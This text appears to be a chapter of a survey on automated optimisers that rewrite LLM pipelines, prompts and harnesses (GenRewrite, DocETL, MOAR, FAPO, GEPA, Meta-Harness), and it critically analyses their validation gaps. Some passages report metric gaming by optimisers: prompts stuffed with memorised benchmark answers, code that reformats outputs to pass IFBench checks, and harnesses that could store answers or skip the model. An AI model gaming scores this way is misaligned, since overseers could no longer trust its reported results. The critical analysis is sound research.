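The optimisers described so far changed the prompts inside a pipeline but kept its steps. From 2024, other optimisers could also split, merge, reorder or replace steps. Restructuring can fix failures that no prompt can. In the encyclopaedia pipeline, for example, no instruction in the answer step can supply an article the search missed. But restructuring can also change what the pipeline computes, even if every prompt in the new version looks sensible.

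Database researchers count a rewritten query as correct only if it returns the same result as the original on every possible database.

### Database queries

Many database queries run slowly because of how they are written. *Query Rewriting via Large Language Models* (Liu and Mozafari, 2024) gives the example of a query that finds the second-highest salary in a company. The original query compares every employee with every other, discards anyone who earns at least as much as all the others, and takes the highest salary left. A language model rewrote it to find the top salary and then the highest salary below it. Both versions always give the same answer, but the rewritten query was about 2,000 times faster on a table with a million rows.

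Liu and Mozafari tested GPT-4 on the 99 queries of TPC-DS, a benchmark that imitates business reports. With one attempt per query, it wrote a correct rewrite for only 45. Some of the others didn't run, and some ran but returned the wrong result. Their system, GenRewrite, tries to repair such rewrites in two stages:

1. GPT-4 describes what each query does and looks for a counterexample, a small set of tables on which the two queries give different results. If it finds one, it uses it to revise the rewrite. This repeats until GPT-4 considers the queries equivalent, up to five times.
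2. The database plans the new query without running it and reports errors such as a wrong column name. GPT-4 corrects these, again in up to five rounds.

The table shows how many of the 99 queries had at least one correct rewrite after one to four independent attempts:

| Correction | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 56 | 65 | 69 |
| Counterexamples only | 51 | 66 | 76 | 82 |
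| Database errors only | 60 | 68 | 73 | 76 |
| Both | 70 | 81 | 87 | 90 |

Even with both corrections, each attempt produced correct rewrites for only 69 to 75 queries. GPT-4 had usually stopped finding counterexamples by then, so it had approved many rewrites that were still wrong. Further attempts help only if a more reliable check can identify the correct rewrites. Liu and Mozafari used a separate testing tool and then inspected the queries by hand.

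Error rates are lower in their main comparison, where 29.3% of plain GPT-4's rewrites and 6.1% of GenRewrite's returned wrong results. But these figures match the share of queries for which five rounds produced no correct rewrite (29 and 6 of 99), so they understate how often a single rewrite is wrong.

Longer queries were harder for GPT-4 to improve. Three of the benchmark queries combine several sources of sales data and then separate them again, which wastes time. GPT-4 suggested removing these steps in six of ten attempts on the shortest query, four of ten on the middle one and none on the longest. None of its rewrites of the middle query was correct at first. They often left out joins that the query needed to compare each customer's sales across years, and a good version took at least three rounds of correction.

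GPT-4 consistently suggested removing the detour when given a hint to avoid it. GenRewrite therefore saves a short description of each successful change and reuses it as a hint for similar queries. With these hints, GenRewrite made the longest of the three queries 5.7 times faster.

A correct rewrite can still slow a query down. Plain GPT-4 rewrote 70 queries correctly, but 23 of them became slower, compared with 2 of 93 for GenRewrite. GenRewrite at least doubled the speed of 21 queries when it used GPT-4 but only 3 when it used the older GPT-3.5, so it would probably do better still with newer models.

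### DocETL: rewriting document pipelines

The database standard, that a rewrite must be exactly equivalent to the original, doesn't work for pipelines that read documents. If a pipeline misses half the relevant clauses in a contract, an exactly equivalent rewrite will miss them too. A useful rewrite has to change the output while still doing the task the user intended, and no formal test can establish that it still does that task.

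Shankar, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *DocETL*, let language models both write and judge such changes. One of their tasks is to find 41 types of clause in legal contracts. The user starts with a single step that reads a contract and lists every clause, and DocETL then proceeds as follows:

1. A validation agent, which is a language model, writes a checking prompt for the task. It might ask whether the output includes every relevant passage and whether each passage really appears in the document.
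2. The validation agent applies this prompt to outputs from a sample of documents. If it is satisfied, DocETL leaves the step alone.
3. Otherwise, DocETL looks for rewrite directives that fit the step. A directive is a template for a change, such as "split the document into chunks, add context to each chunk, process the chunks and combine the results". DocETL has 13 of them.
4. A generation agent, also a language model, fills in the template by writing the new prompts and output fields. For numbers that a model can't easily guess, such as the chunk size, DocETL tries several values.
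5. DocETL treats each new step in the same way, so it may split a step again.
6. The validation agent rates every candidate's outputs on the sample documents and compares the six best candidates in pairs. The winner replaces the original step.

For the contracts, DocETL replaced the single step with 21 parallel ones, each looking for one to three related types of clause, and a final step that combined the results. On 50 contracts, the share of clauses found rose from 43% to 72%, and the share of extracted passages that were correct rose from 34% to 40%. A passage needed only a small overlap with the one experts had marked to count as a match. Running the new pipeline cost $1.46 instead of $0.08.

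The user doesn't have to supply correct answers, but the result depends on the validation agent's judgement. When Shankar and colleagues had models write 30 other versions of the contract pipeline, some scored higher than the one DocETL had chosen. The search is partly random, so it may never have tried those versions.

In another task, the pipeline had to pick positive and negative reviews of a video game and return their ID numbers. In the original pipeline, 46.5% of the IDs did not exist. DocETL added a step in which a model checks the selected reviews and asks for corrections, but 31.2% of the final IDs were still invented. A few lines of code could catch every invented ID by checking the IDs against the source. DocETL lets users add such checks themselves.

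Shankar and colleagues also left out rewrites that add a step to discard irrelevant documents, because the agents relied too much on the wording of the prompt and tended to keep too much.

### A rewrite that loses a definition

Suppose a company wants to know the countries where each of its suppliers has agreed not to sell competing goods. Page one of one contract defines "Territory" as Norway and Sweden, and a clause near the end bars the supplier from selling competing goods "in the Territory". The original pipeline gives the model the whole contract at once, and the model sometimes misses the clause, so the optimiser splits each contract into chunks of 8,000 words and gives the model each chunk together with the one before it.

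The optimiser tests this rewrite on five contracts, all shorter than 16,000 words. Each has at most two chunks, so the model always has page one in its input when it reads the clause. It answers correctly, so the rewrite passes.

Later the pipeline processes a 40,000-word contract. The clause is in the fifth chunk, which the model reads alongside only the fourth. The model may answer "the Territory" or guess a country from an address. Either answer has the right format, so the pipeline reports no error. The final step can't correct the answer because it receives only the results from each chunk.

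If 5% of the company's contracts are this long, a random sample of five has a 77% chance of containing none of them. DocETL lowers this risk by choosing longer documents more often. If the long contracts are five times as long as the others and DocETL picks documents in proportion to length, the chance falls to 31%. A larger sample helps more, but including a long contract doesn't guarantee that the optimiser will reject the rewrite. One wrong answer in 40 lowers the average by only 2.5 points, and the rewrite may gain more than that on the other contracts.

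To avoid the problem, one DocETL directive extracts information from the first page, such as the date and the parties, and passes it to every chunk. DocETL can also show the whole first chunk alongside each later one. But on short sample contracts, a version with this extra context would score no better than one without it, so the optimiser would have no basis for choosing it. Shankar and colleagues warn that sample documents may not represent the full dataset. Their example is a document too long for the model to read, which, unlike a lost definition, causes a visible error.

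### MOAR: scoring the whole pipeline

DocETL improves a pipeline from the first step to the last, but the best version of an early step can depend on a later one. For instance, an extraction step that returns long passages may look worse on its own than one that returns short passages, but may lead to a better final answer if the next step needs the context to recognise duplicates. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced MOAR, a new optimiser for DocETL that scores only complete pipelines. It has more than 30 directives, including ones that merge two steps, swap their order or replace a model call with code.

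MOAR builds a tree of pipelines, with the user's version at the root and each rewrite as a new branch. It runs every pipeline on 40 sample documents to measure its accuracy and cost. The value of a pipeline $P$ is

$$\delta(P) = a(P) - A(P),$$

where $a(P)$ is its accuracy on the samples and $A(P)$ is the best accuracy of any other pipeline that costs no more. If $P$ scores 70% and the best alternative at the same or lower cost scores 65%, then $\delta(P)$ is 5 points.

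To decide which pipeline to rewrite next, MOAR starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

$$U(P) = \bar{\delta}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n_P}}.$$

Here $\bar{\delta}(P)$ is the average value of $P$ and all the pipelines derived from it, $n_P$ is the number of pipelines in that group, and $n_{\text{parent}}$ is the same count for the pipeline that $P$ came from. The first term favours branches that have produced good pipelines, and the second favours branches that MOAR has rarely explored. MOAR also limits how many times it rewrites any one pipeline, so that it tries longer sequences of changes.

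A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, then picks a directive and fills it in. Wei and colleagues noticed that the model struggled to choose suitable rewrites when the prompt contained the full specifications of all the directives, each with its own parameters and examples. MOAR now shows the model only each directive's name, a short description and advice on when to use it, then loads the full specification of the one it picks. The researchers did not measure how much this helped. Liu and Mozafari similarly observed that too many hints, or irrelevant ones, could lead to incorrect rewrites of database queries.

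Some rewrites fail before they are scored. The model may pick a directive that doesn't fit the chosen step, or write a pipeline that the system can't read. MOAR then prompts the model again and discards the rewrite if the second attempt also fails. Wei and colleagues don't say how often these failures happened with GPT-5. When they replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, it tried to apply directives to the wrong kind of step, produced malformed text, and never found a competitive pipeline. Two larger open models did about as well as GPT-5.

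Even among the pipelines that ran, between 56% and 79%, depending on the task, were neither among the best at their cost nor a step towards one that was.

Wei and colleagues tested the results on 100 new documents for each of six tasks. MOAR had the highest accuracy on five of them. On the sixth, finding errors in clinical notes, a GPT-5 agent with the new directives but not the search algorithm did slightly better. Much of the improvement on some tasks came from switching models. On three tasks, the best result from running the user's original pipeline with each of the 11 available models was within five points of MOAR's best accuracy. Restructuring made a real difference on the other three, where MOAR's best accuracy was between 1.3 and 8.6 times as high.

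MOAR's largest lead over other methods was on a task about reports of paranormal events, where it scored 37.3 and the next best method scored 7.2. This lead needs some caution because the score reflects the number of distinct locations found per type of event. A pipeline could raise it by merging event types into broader categories, without finding any more locations.

### Workflows as code, and FAPO

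ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) and AFlow, two optimisers from 2024, search over workflows written as ordinary code instead of using a fixed list of directives. In ADAS, a language model writes a new program, tests it on validation cases and adds it to an archive, which it consults when writing the next one. AFlow repeatedly edits existing workflows and, like MOAR, uses a tree search to choose which version to edit next. Its ready-made parts include voting over several answers, so some of its gains may come from making more model calls per case. Neither method requires any evidence beyond a good validation score that a new workflow does the same job as the old one.

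FAPO, published in June 2026, puts more limits on structural changes. Its coding agent edits prompts first, and changes settings or steps only if prompt edits stop helping, the developer has allowed such changes, and an analysis of the failures points to a bottleneck that prompts are unlikely to fix.

On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1-mini, the analysis found 13 answers that were too wordy, 8 cases where the model declined to answer and 17 wrong answers. One prompt edit added an instruction to answer briefly, and the next added an instruction to always answer. Together they raised validation accuracy from 39% to 70%. The analysis then traced the remaining failures to retrieval, but the version with the best validation score still had only prompt changes.

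Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six benchmarks. The table shows test scores averaged over three task models, with three runs for each:

| Benchmark | Original | GEPA | FAPO | What FAPO changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50% | 62% | 68% | Prompts |
| LiveBench-Math | 38% | 53% | 62% | Prompts |
| AIME | 33% | 37% | 34% | Prompts |
| Papillon (protecting private details) | 74% | 91% | 95% | Prompts |
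| HoVer | 32% | 48% | 84% | Prompts and structure |
| IFBench | 28% | 49% | 81% | Prompts and structure |

FAPO beat GEPA by an average of 33.8 points on the two benchmarks where FAPO changed the pipeline's structure, and by an average of 4.3 points on the other four. GEPA could edit only instructions, so the larger lead shows how much changing the structure can add, but not that FAPO searches better.

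On HoVer, FAPO increased the number of search rounds from three to four or five, so each claim takes more work to check. On IFBench, it added code that edits responses to meet the user's formatting constraints. The benchmark checks only those constraints, so the score doesn't measure whether the edited responses are still good answers.

The results also varied widely between runs. With Gemma 3 12B on IFBench, the standard deviation over three runs was 29 points, because a run could do very well if it found a structural fix and much worse if it changed only prompts. The failure analysis determines whether a run tries a structural fix. It applies simple rules first, and then a language model examines the failures more closely. One rule estimates the quality of a search by counting the words shared by the question and the retrieved text, so an article that answers the question in different words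 can look like a failed search.

For each run, FAPO reports the test score of the version that scored best on validation. Its reviewer checks each proposed change for leaked answers and confirms that the pipeline still works with the scorer. The agent saves every attempt as a new file, which preserves the record of what it tried. These protections depend partly on the agent and the reviewer following written rules. Kassianik and colleagues note that tasks are isolated by how the workspace is organised, not by an operating-system sandbox. The lack of a sandbox matters more for the later optimisers that may edit all the harness code.

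### What each check misses

A proof of equivalence is the strongest check on a rewritten database query. Proof tools translate the original and rewritten queries into logic and try to show that both return the same results on every database. No tool can settle this for every pair of SQL queries, so a complex query may be left undecided. A proof also doesn't show that the original query was right.

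An easier check is to have a tool run both queries on example databases. Any difference in the results shows that the rewrite is wrong, but a wrong rewrite can still pass every test. For example, a SQL query might list the customers whose number is "not in" a list of blocked numbers. If that list contains an empty entry (NULL), the query returns nobody, while a common rewrite using "not exists" ignores the entry. The two queries give the same results on every test database without empty entries.

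Before running a pipeline, MOAR can check types and schemas to make sure that each step has the right kind of input and that the final output has the expected fields. Wei and colleagues say that preserving the intent of the original prompts, however, "cannot be formally verified". For example, when MOAR swaps two steps, its formal condition requires only that they write to different fields, so a language model has to judge whether one step needs information that the other produces.

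Running the new pipeline on samples can reveal a change in meaning, but only if the samples include a case that the change affects. One MOAR directive puts a cheap filter in front of an expensive one. If the task is to find police reports of violent incidents with firearms, the cheap filter might look for words such as "gun", "pistol", "firearm" and "weapon". A report that mentions only a revolver would never reach the model that makes the final decision. If 2% of the reports are like this, there is a 45% chance that 40 samples will contain none.

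In MOAR's experiments, the average accuracy of the best pipelines was 4.7 points lower on new documents than on the samples. The change ranged from a 0.6-point rise on contracts to a 9.7-point fall on company sustainability reports. Selection inflation probably explains part of the drop.

The reference answers used for scoring can also be wrong. For a task about the side effects of drugs, Wei and colleagues had GPT-5 review 192 predictions, drawn from 50 medical papers, that the benchmark had marked as wrong. GPT-5 judged only 8 to be real mistakes. The researchers checked 50 of its judgements by hand and agreed with all of them. An optimiser that scores against such labels may reject a good rewrite.

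A language model can check a pipeline's output without reference answers, but it checks only what it is asked about. Shankar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to assess summaries of police misconduct. It checked whether each officer's name referred to a real person, whether the summary gave dates and locations, and whether it described the misconduct in detail. Its answers matched those of one of the researchers in 92 to 97% of the cases that the researcher checked. But all three questions are about summaries that the pipeline has written, so the score doesn't fall if a rewrite causes the pipeline to miss an officer entirely. To find such omissions, someone has to read some of the original files and list the officers who should appear.

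## Long reflective prompts and memorised answers, 2025 to 2026

GEPA edits only the instructions in a pipeline, but it can turn a short prompt into several thousand words. In an October 2026 study of a research agent, memorised answers to training cases made up nearly half of the text that GEPA selected. The researchers tested whether these answers had any effect.

### How GEPA searches

In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) works on one step of the pipeline per round, taking the steps in turn. The proposer reads three training cases and any written comments from the scorer, then rewrites that step's prompt. On HotpotQA, the comments list the articles that the search has yet to find. GEPA tests the new prompt first on the same three cases and then on a separate selection set (the validation set).

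The proposer also has standing instructions to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the new prompt, since the task model may not have that information later. This makes sense if the facts are a company's refund rules, but in a set of factual questions, the niche facts in three cases include the answers to those cases.

A copied answer can pass the test on those three cases because the proposer has just read them, but it doesn't help on a selection set with different questions and facts.

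An optimised prompt can mix general advice with particular facts. GEPA's starting prompt for the second search on HotpotQA only named the inputs and the output. The final prompt contains the general advice that the first search usually covers one entity and the second should look for connected entities the question also needs. It also contains an example in which the question is about a whole region but the first search found only a small parish, with the suggested query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". That query presumably came from a training case.

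GEPA keeps a set of candidates, each with the best or joint-best score on at least one selection case. If it always rewrote the candidate with the best average, it could get stuck on variations of one idea. Suppose candidate A solves cases 1 and 2, B solves cases 1, 2 and 3, and C solves only case 4. GEPA drops A because B does at least as well on every case. It picks between B and C at random, in proportion to the number of cases on which each leads, so B has a 75% chance and C has 25%. C has the lowest average but may contain an instruction that would improve B. It may also have solved case 4 by luck. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

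GEPA can also merge two candidates that share an ancestor but improved different steps. In the encyclopaedia pipeline, one candidate might have a better query prompt and another a better answer prompt, and the merged version uses both. If both candidates rewrote the same step, GEPA uses the prompt from the higher-scoring one. The proposer writes no new text for a merge, and GEPA merged candidates at most five times per run.

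GEPA uses most of its runs to score candidates on the selection set. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tests variants that develop several candidates at once and do 20 full validations instead of 30. The variants had the best score in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, although several variants were compared with only one version of GEPA.

### Reported gains

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, TextGrad and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's weights. The table shows average test scores over six benchmarks:

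| Method | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| GRPO | not tested | 48.9% |
| MIPROv2 | 58.7% | 47.8% |
| TextGrad | 59.1% | not tested |
| GEPA | 65.2% | 54.9% |
| GEPA with merging | 66.4% | 52.4% |

GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per benchmark, and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO scored higher on AIME, with 38% to GEPA's 32%. Developers who train models with GRPO may use hundreds of thousands of runs, so the comparison shows that GEPA learns more from a limited number of runs, but not that it would do better regardless of how many were used.

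Merging helped GPT-4.1 Mini but hurt Qwen3 8B, mostly because of IFBench, where accuracy fell from 36.9% with the original prompts to 28.2%. GEPA always includes the original among its candidates, so the merged version must have scored at least as well on the selection set. But the IFBench test set contains types of constraint that don't appear in the training or selection sets, so the selection set couldn't reveal overfitting to the types it shared with the training examples.

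Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that worked examples carried over to new cases better than instructions did. Agrawal and colleagues report the opposite for GEPA, whose scores dropped less from validation to test than those of methods that also choose worked examples. They suggest that newer models are better at following instructions and at working out what went wrong. Their selection sets were also fairly large, with 300 cases on three of the six benchmarks, and many developers have far fewer.

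### A retest with newer models

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues ran GEPA on two newer models that reason before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026). They also tried SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice placed alongside the prompt and accepts an edit only if the validation score rises. The validation sets had 50 or 100 cases. The test sets had 500 cases for HotpotQA and 250 for the competition problems in MATH-500.

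| Model | Task | Optimiser | Validation gain (points) | Test gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | HotpotQA | GEPA | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek | MATH-500 | GEPA | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | GEPA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 15.6 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | MATH-500 | GEPA | 5.1 | 7.6 |
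| Qwen | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 3.6 |

GEPA's validation gains come from a combined score that also rewards the right format, so its two columns are not on quite the same scale. SkillOpt's fall from 15.6 to −3.2 overstates the overfitting because the two gains have different baselines. The validation gain is measured against SkillOpt's starting document, which scored only 62.0 on the validation cases, and the test gain against a plain prompt, which scored 82.2 on the test cases.

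With DeepSeek on MATH-500, GEPA's prompt fixed 18 test answers and broke 4. In 12 of the 18 cases, the original response had used up its 4,096 tokens without giving an answer. In the other six, the answer was right but the scorer rejected its notation. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty mathematics. The gain held on new problems because the new prompt made the model give a short answer in the expected notation.

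SkillOpt's mathematics document for DeepSeek contained some useful strategies, but also a fact about distances in a regular octahedron and a special case for triangles with sides 8, 15 and 17. Both evidently came from particular training problems. Its validation gain was 6.0 points, about what the best of 20 worthless edits would gain by chance.

### A research agent tested on separate topics

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues applied GEPA to an agent that answers questions from a fixed collection of news articles and cites its sources. The agent has two prompts, one for an orchestrator, which plans the work and writes the report, and one for a researcher, which searches the articles. GPT-5.4 ran the agent and GPT-5.5 wrote the rewrites. The score for a report was

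$$R = g\,(0.25\,l + 0.30\,r + 0.30\,f + 0.15\,n),$$

where $g$ is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. The other terms run from 0 to 1 and measure whether the cited links exist ($l$), whether the sources are relevant ($r$), whether they support the specific claims ($f$) and whether the citations are numbered properly ($n$). Language models judged $r$, $f$ and borderline answers.

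The researchers grouped the questions by source article before splitting them. The training and validation sets had 24 tasks each, on 12 topics each, and the test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics. No topic appeared in more than one set. They repeated the whole optimisation with three random seeds:

| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | 95% interval for the test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 |
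| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 |

The average test gain was 0.107, so GEPA improved the agent on unseen topics. But the validation gain in the first run was about 2.6 times the test gain.

In that run, 287 test tasks improved, 147 got worse and 66 stayed the same. The gain came mostly from better citations. On a sample of 200 test tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 53% to 62%. The share of right answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%, as twelve answers became right and six became wrong. The new prompts required the agent to put the answer first, make one claim per citation, check that the page supports the claim and cite only pages in the collection. Putting the answer first sometimes led the agent to commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

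The winning prompts also contained sections headed "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints", which listed training questions word for word with their answers and source links. One entry gave how many languages a model supports, and another gave the date of a central bank's policy. Such entries made up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's.

### What the memorised text did

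This text is unlikely to explain the gap between the validation and test gains. The validation tasks shared no topic with the training tasks, so an answer copied from a training question should help no more in validation than on the test.

Lumer and colleagues also tested directly whether the memorised text raised the score. Without any further optimisation, they ran the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions, and on 96 new questions about the same 12 topics:

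| Questions | Number | Original score | Winning score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 24 | 0.695 | 0.784 | 0.090 |
| New questions, topics with memorised answers | 48 | 0.559 | 0.630 | 0.071 |
| New questions, other training topics | 48 | 0.627 | 0.781 | 0.154 |

The gain was only 0.090 on the questions whose answers the prompt could contain, close to the 0.079 on unseen topics. On new questions, the gain was smaller for topics with memorised answers than for the others. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the memorised text did not raise scores, and that the gap came from choosing the best of several noisy scores.

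The first conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. Across the 500 test tasks, the change per task had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The interval around 0.090 runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.22, which includes both 0.079 and 0.202. The difference between the two groups of new questions is only about 1.3 standard errors.

Memorised answers also had little room to raise scores on the training questions. The original agent already answered about 22 of the 24 correctly because it could look the facts up, and the winning prompts did no better. Several memorised answers didn't match the dataset's. A clearer test would compare the winning prompts on the training questions with and without their memorised sections. Memorised answers might also matter more in a pipeline that can't search. Lumer and colleagues studied one agent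 on one collection of news, and expect more memorisation in narrow fields where the same names keep coming up.

Selection among noisy scores explains the gap well. GEPA fully validated six rewrites in the first run. If all six were equally good and their errors independent, the winner would look about 0.08 better than it was, according to the formula for selection inflation. Adding that to the true gain of about 0.08 gives 0.16, and the measured gain of 0.202 is within one standard error of this. Lumer and colleagues also note that the gap varied from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three runs, as it would if noise caused it. This is weaker evidence, because each run chose different prompts, which may have contained different amounts of memorised text.

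The study of clinical-note checkers, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, shows the same effect without any sign of memorised answers. In its main campaign, the optimiser accepted 15 new prompts over 30 rounds, basing its decisions on 20 consultations. On 47 held-out consultations, the final prompts for the two checkers changed the score by −2.3 and +0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

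*P^2O* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's weights with the help of prompts from GEPA, and argues that GEPA finds real strategies instead of leaking answers. The proposer saw fewer than 300 problems, less than 15% of the hard ones, and each new prompt had to raise the score on a separate set of 300 problems. The trained model beat one trained with GRPO alone by 21.5 points on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 on the 2025 AIME, which copied answers could hardly explain. But a prompt can contain both useful strategies and copied answers, and GEPA accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole, so a rewrite with one good rule can pass validation even if it also contains a page of useless answers.

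### Itemised feedback and a shorter recipe

Lumer and colleagues also varied the feedback that the proposer received. It normally included comments on each part of the score, such as a link that didn't exist or a page that didn't support a claim. They ran each of four versions with two random seeds and scored all the resulting prompts in the same way on 120 test tasks:

| Feedback | Validation gain | Test gain |
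|---|---|---|
| Itemised comments | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Itemised comments, scores on a three-level scale | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Itemised comments, each output scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| A single overall score | 0.040 | −0.021 |

The test gain disappeared when the proposer was given only a single score. This is consistent with the warning in GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from its developers, that scores without comments can make the results much worse. But Lumer and colleagues call the comparison directional, and the fall on the test is particularly uncertain because it came from only one of the two single-score runs. In the other run, GEPA found no rewrite it could accept.

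Scoring each output three times did not increase the test gain, though the two runs' results were closer together. More reliable scores should reduce selection inflation, but they can't improve the set of candidates.

Lumer and colleagues tested whether the simple, useful rules in the winning prompts work without the rest. They removed the memorised sections and two examples that contained answers. On 100 test tasks, the trimmed prompts scored 0.731, compared with 0.684 for the original prompts and 0.767 for the full winning ones. They recovered 57% of the gain, though that percentage is rough with so few tasks. The trimmed prompts' gain of 0.047 over the originals has a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.106, so it could be chance, as could the 0.036 difference between the trimmed and full winning prompts.

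The paper describes the recipe as hand-written, but it was made by cutting down GEPA's prompts. The result suggests that a developer could safely delete much of what GEPA wrote. It doesn't show that someone who had never seen GEPA's prompts would have thought of the same rules.

### Prompts that keep growing

The first run produced seven candidates, including the original. Each rewrite changed one of the two prompts. The percentages show how much of each prompt consisted of memorised answers:

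| Candidate | Rewritten from | Validation score | Orchestrator's prompt | Researcher's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | – | 0.672 | 679 words (0%) | 390 words (0%) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.725 | 679 words (0%) | 1,075 words (39%) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.795 | 1,460 words (40%) | 1,075 words (39%) |
| 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 1,460 words (40%) | 1,608 words (40%) |
| 4 (winner) | 2 | 0.874 | 2,536 words (52%) | 1,075 words (39%) |
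| 5 | 4 | 0.805 | 2,536 words (52%) | 1,503 words (72%) |
| 6 | 4 | 0.840 | 3,261 words (54%) | 1,075 words (39%) |

Every rewrite made a prompt longer. The winner has 3,611 words in total, more than three times as many as the original, and nearly half of them are memorised answers. The prompts grow because the proposer gets three new cases each time and adds whatever seems relevant to them, and the search doesn't remove additions that have no effect on the score. GEPA's developers say that it doesn't optimise for brevity unless the user adds a penalty for length.

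Their guide also says that early prompts often contain material from training examples, which GEPA later turns into general rules as it makes the prompts more concise. Here, the memorised share instead rose from the first rewrite to the winning prompt. But this search was limited to 240 agent runs, a fraction of what Agrawal and colleagues used, and a longer one might have condensed the prompts.

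Lumer and colleagues take the lower scores of candidates 5 and 6, the two longest, as a sign that prompts can grow too long. But the falls of 0.069 and 0.034 are within the noise expected on 24 tasks. Candidate 5 may also have scored lower because the proposer deleted instructions that the agent needed. Its new researcher prompt gained about 660 words of memorised answers but lost about 235 words of other text.

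Long reflective prompts can still be shorter than the prompts other optimisers produce. GEPA's were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, which contain whole worked examples. But reflective prompts still add tokens to every request. In Giummarra and colleagues' tests with Qwen, the average input for a mathematics problem grew from 163 tokens to 1,414. The answers became shorter, but the total number of tokens still rose by 63%.

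Irrelevant text in a prompt can also do harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. It added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a prompt for AIME problems, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended by copying the placeholder from the format instruction instead of filling in the answer. The trivia was selected because it lowered accuracy, so ordinary irrelevant text should do far less damage.

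### A clinical case without a gap

Tuning on a small set doesn't always produce a visible gap. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had a model read hospital discharge summaries and fill in 17 items, such as whether the patient lives alone, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin tried three wordings of the prompt, and the one written as a questionnaire often produced different answers from the other two.

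A larger model rewrote that prompt after reading examples of the disagreements. The procedure accepted a rewrite only if the required fields and permitted values stayed the same. After two rounds on 150 summaries, targeted disagreements had fallen from 547 to 75. Murin then froze all three prompts and ran them once on another 150 summaries that had not been used in the tuning.

Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median was 0.70 on both the summaries used for tuning and the new ones. On three larger samples it was slightly lower, between 0.65 and 0.67, but the difference was within the range expected from chance.

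This is a much easier test than the one Lumer and colleagues set. The optimiser rewrote one prompt for two rounds, so it had little chance to pick a candidate that scored well by luck. The median also covers all three pairs of prompts, one of which didn't include the rewritten prompt, so it could hide a drop in agreement on the items that the rewrites targeted. Kappa measures whether the prompts agree, not whether they are right. Murin had no human experts' answers to check them against, so a rewrite that made the third prompt repeat the mistakes of the other two would have raised the score on both sets.

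## Optimisers that rewrite the program, 2026

GEPA and earlier prompt optimisers left the rest of the pipeline's code unchanged. In 2026, several groups let a coding agent rewrite everything around the model, which researchers call the harness: the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the control code that determines when to call the task model and what input to give it. A new harness can bring a real improvement, such as a better search or a check on the output. But the score may also go up because the harness stores answers in a table, calls the model twenty times instead of once, or stops calling it altogether.

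### How Meta-Harness searches

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple loop. The proposer is the coding agent Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and each harness is a single Python file.

1. The optimiser runs a few existing harnesses on the search set, which is another name for the training examples.
2. It saves each harness in a folder with its code, its scores and full traces of its runs.
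3. The proposer searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools, works out what went wrong and writes two or three new harnesses.
4. The optimiser checks that each new harness has the right interface, scores it on the search set and saves the results in a new folder.
5. After about 20 rounds, the optimiser returns the harnesses that offer the best accuracy for their cost.

Meta-Harness's proposer has far more evidence than GEPA's, which reads three cases per rewrite. A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs. In a run on command-line tasks, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round, most of them old code and traces. Reading the traces seems to matter. On a text classification task, the best harness scored 56.7% on the search set when the proposer could read them, 41.3% when it had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it had code, scores and summaries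 written by a language model.

The log of the command-line run shows how the proposer uses this history. Its first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%, compared with 64.4% for the starting harness. The proposer attributed the drop to the prompt and tested the bug fixes without it, which scored 63.3%. Three more changes to the prompt and control code also lowered the score. In the seventh round, the proposer kept the existing code and added a step that lists the installed programming languages, package managers and files before the first model call. This was the best candidate of the run.

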